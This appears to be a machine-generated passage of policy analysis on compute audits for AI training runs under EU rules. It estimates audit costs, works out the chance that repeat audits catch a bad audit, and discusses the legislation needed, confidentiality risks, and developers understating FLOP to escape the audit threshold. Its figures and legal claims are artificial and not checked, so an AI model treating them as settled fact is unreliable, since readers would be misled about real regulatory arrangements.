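The fund pays the auditor €500,000 for each audit. Each of the two hosts spends €600,000 a year on three specialists, which adds €60,000 per audit for both hosts combined. If a repeat costs as much as the original, the four repeats add €100,000 per audit. The developer therefore pays €660,000 per audit, which is small compared with the cost of a training run near the threshold, probably millions or tens of millions of euros.

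If one of the 20 audits were bad each year, the repeat audits would have a 20% chance of including it in any one year and a 67% chance of including at least one bad audit over five years (1 − 0.8^5). The assessors who attend half the audits might catch some of the bad ones that aren't repeated.

The scheme would need new legislation, because the AI Act doesn't require compute audits and the 2008 regulation normally requires auditors to seek accreditation from the national body in their home country. Other national bodies might also resent losing this work to the two hosts.

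Random assignment would remove the auditor's fear of losing a client. But after a few years, all five auditors would probably have seen confidential records from most of the developers, which would give a spy or thief more people to target.

Several earlier objections would remain. Developers and auditors could still disagree about whether to count a rejected batch of training data, and binding rules would soon have to deal with training methods that nobody had thought of when the rules were written. The two hosts would have to evaluate each other, and their few specialists would soon know one another well. The repeated audits would partly guard against this, but only Commission staff would carry them out.

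A developer could also avoid the audit by reporting 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took more than 10^25. The model's size or the developer's electricity use should make such a large understatement easier to detect than one of a few per cent, but inspectors would have to find it, and they would still need permission to enter data centres in other countries. China would also have no more reason to trust two European accreditation bodies than one.
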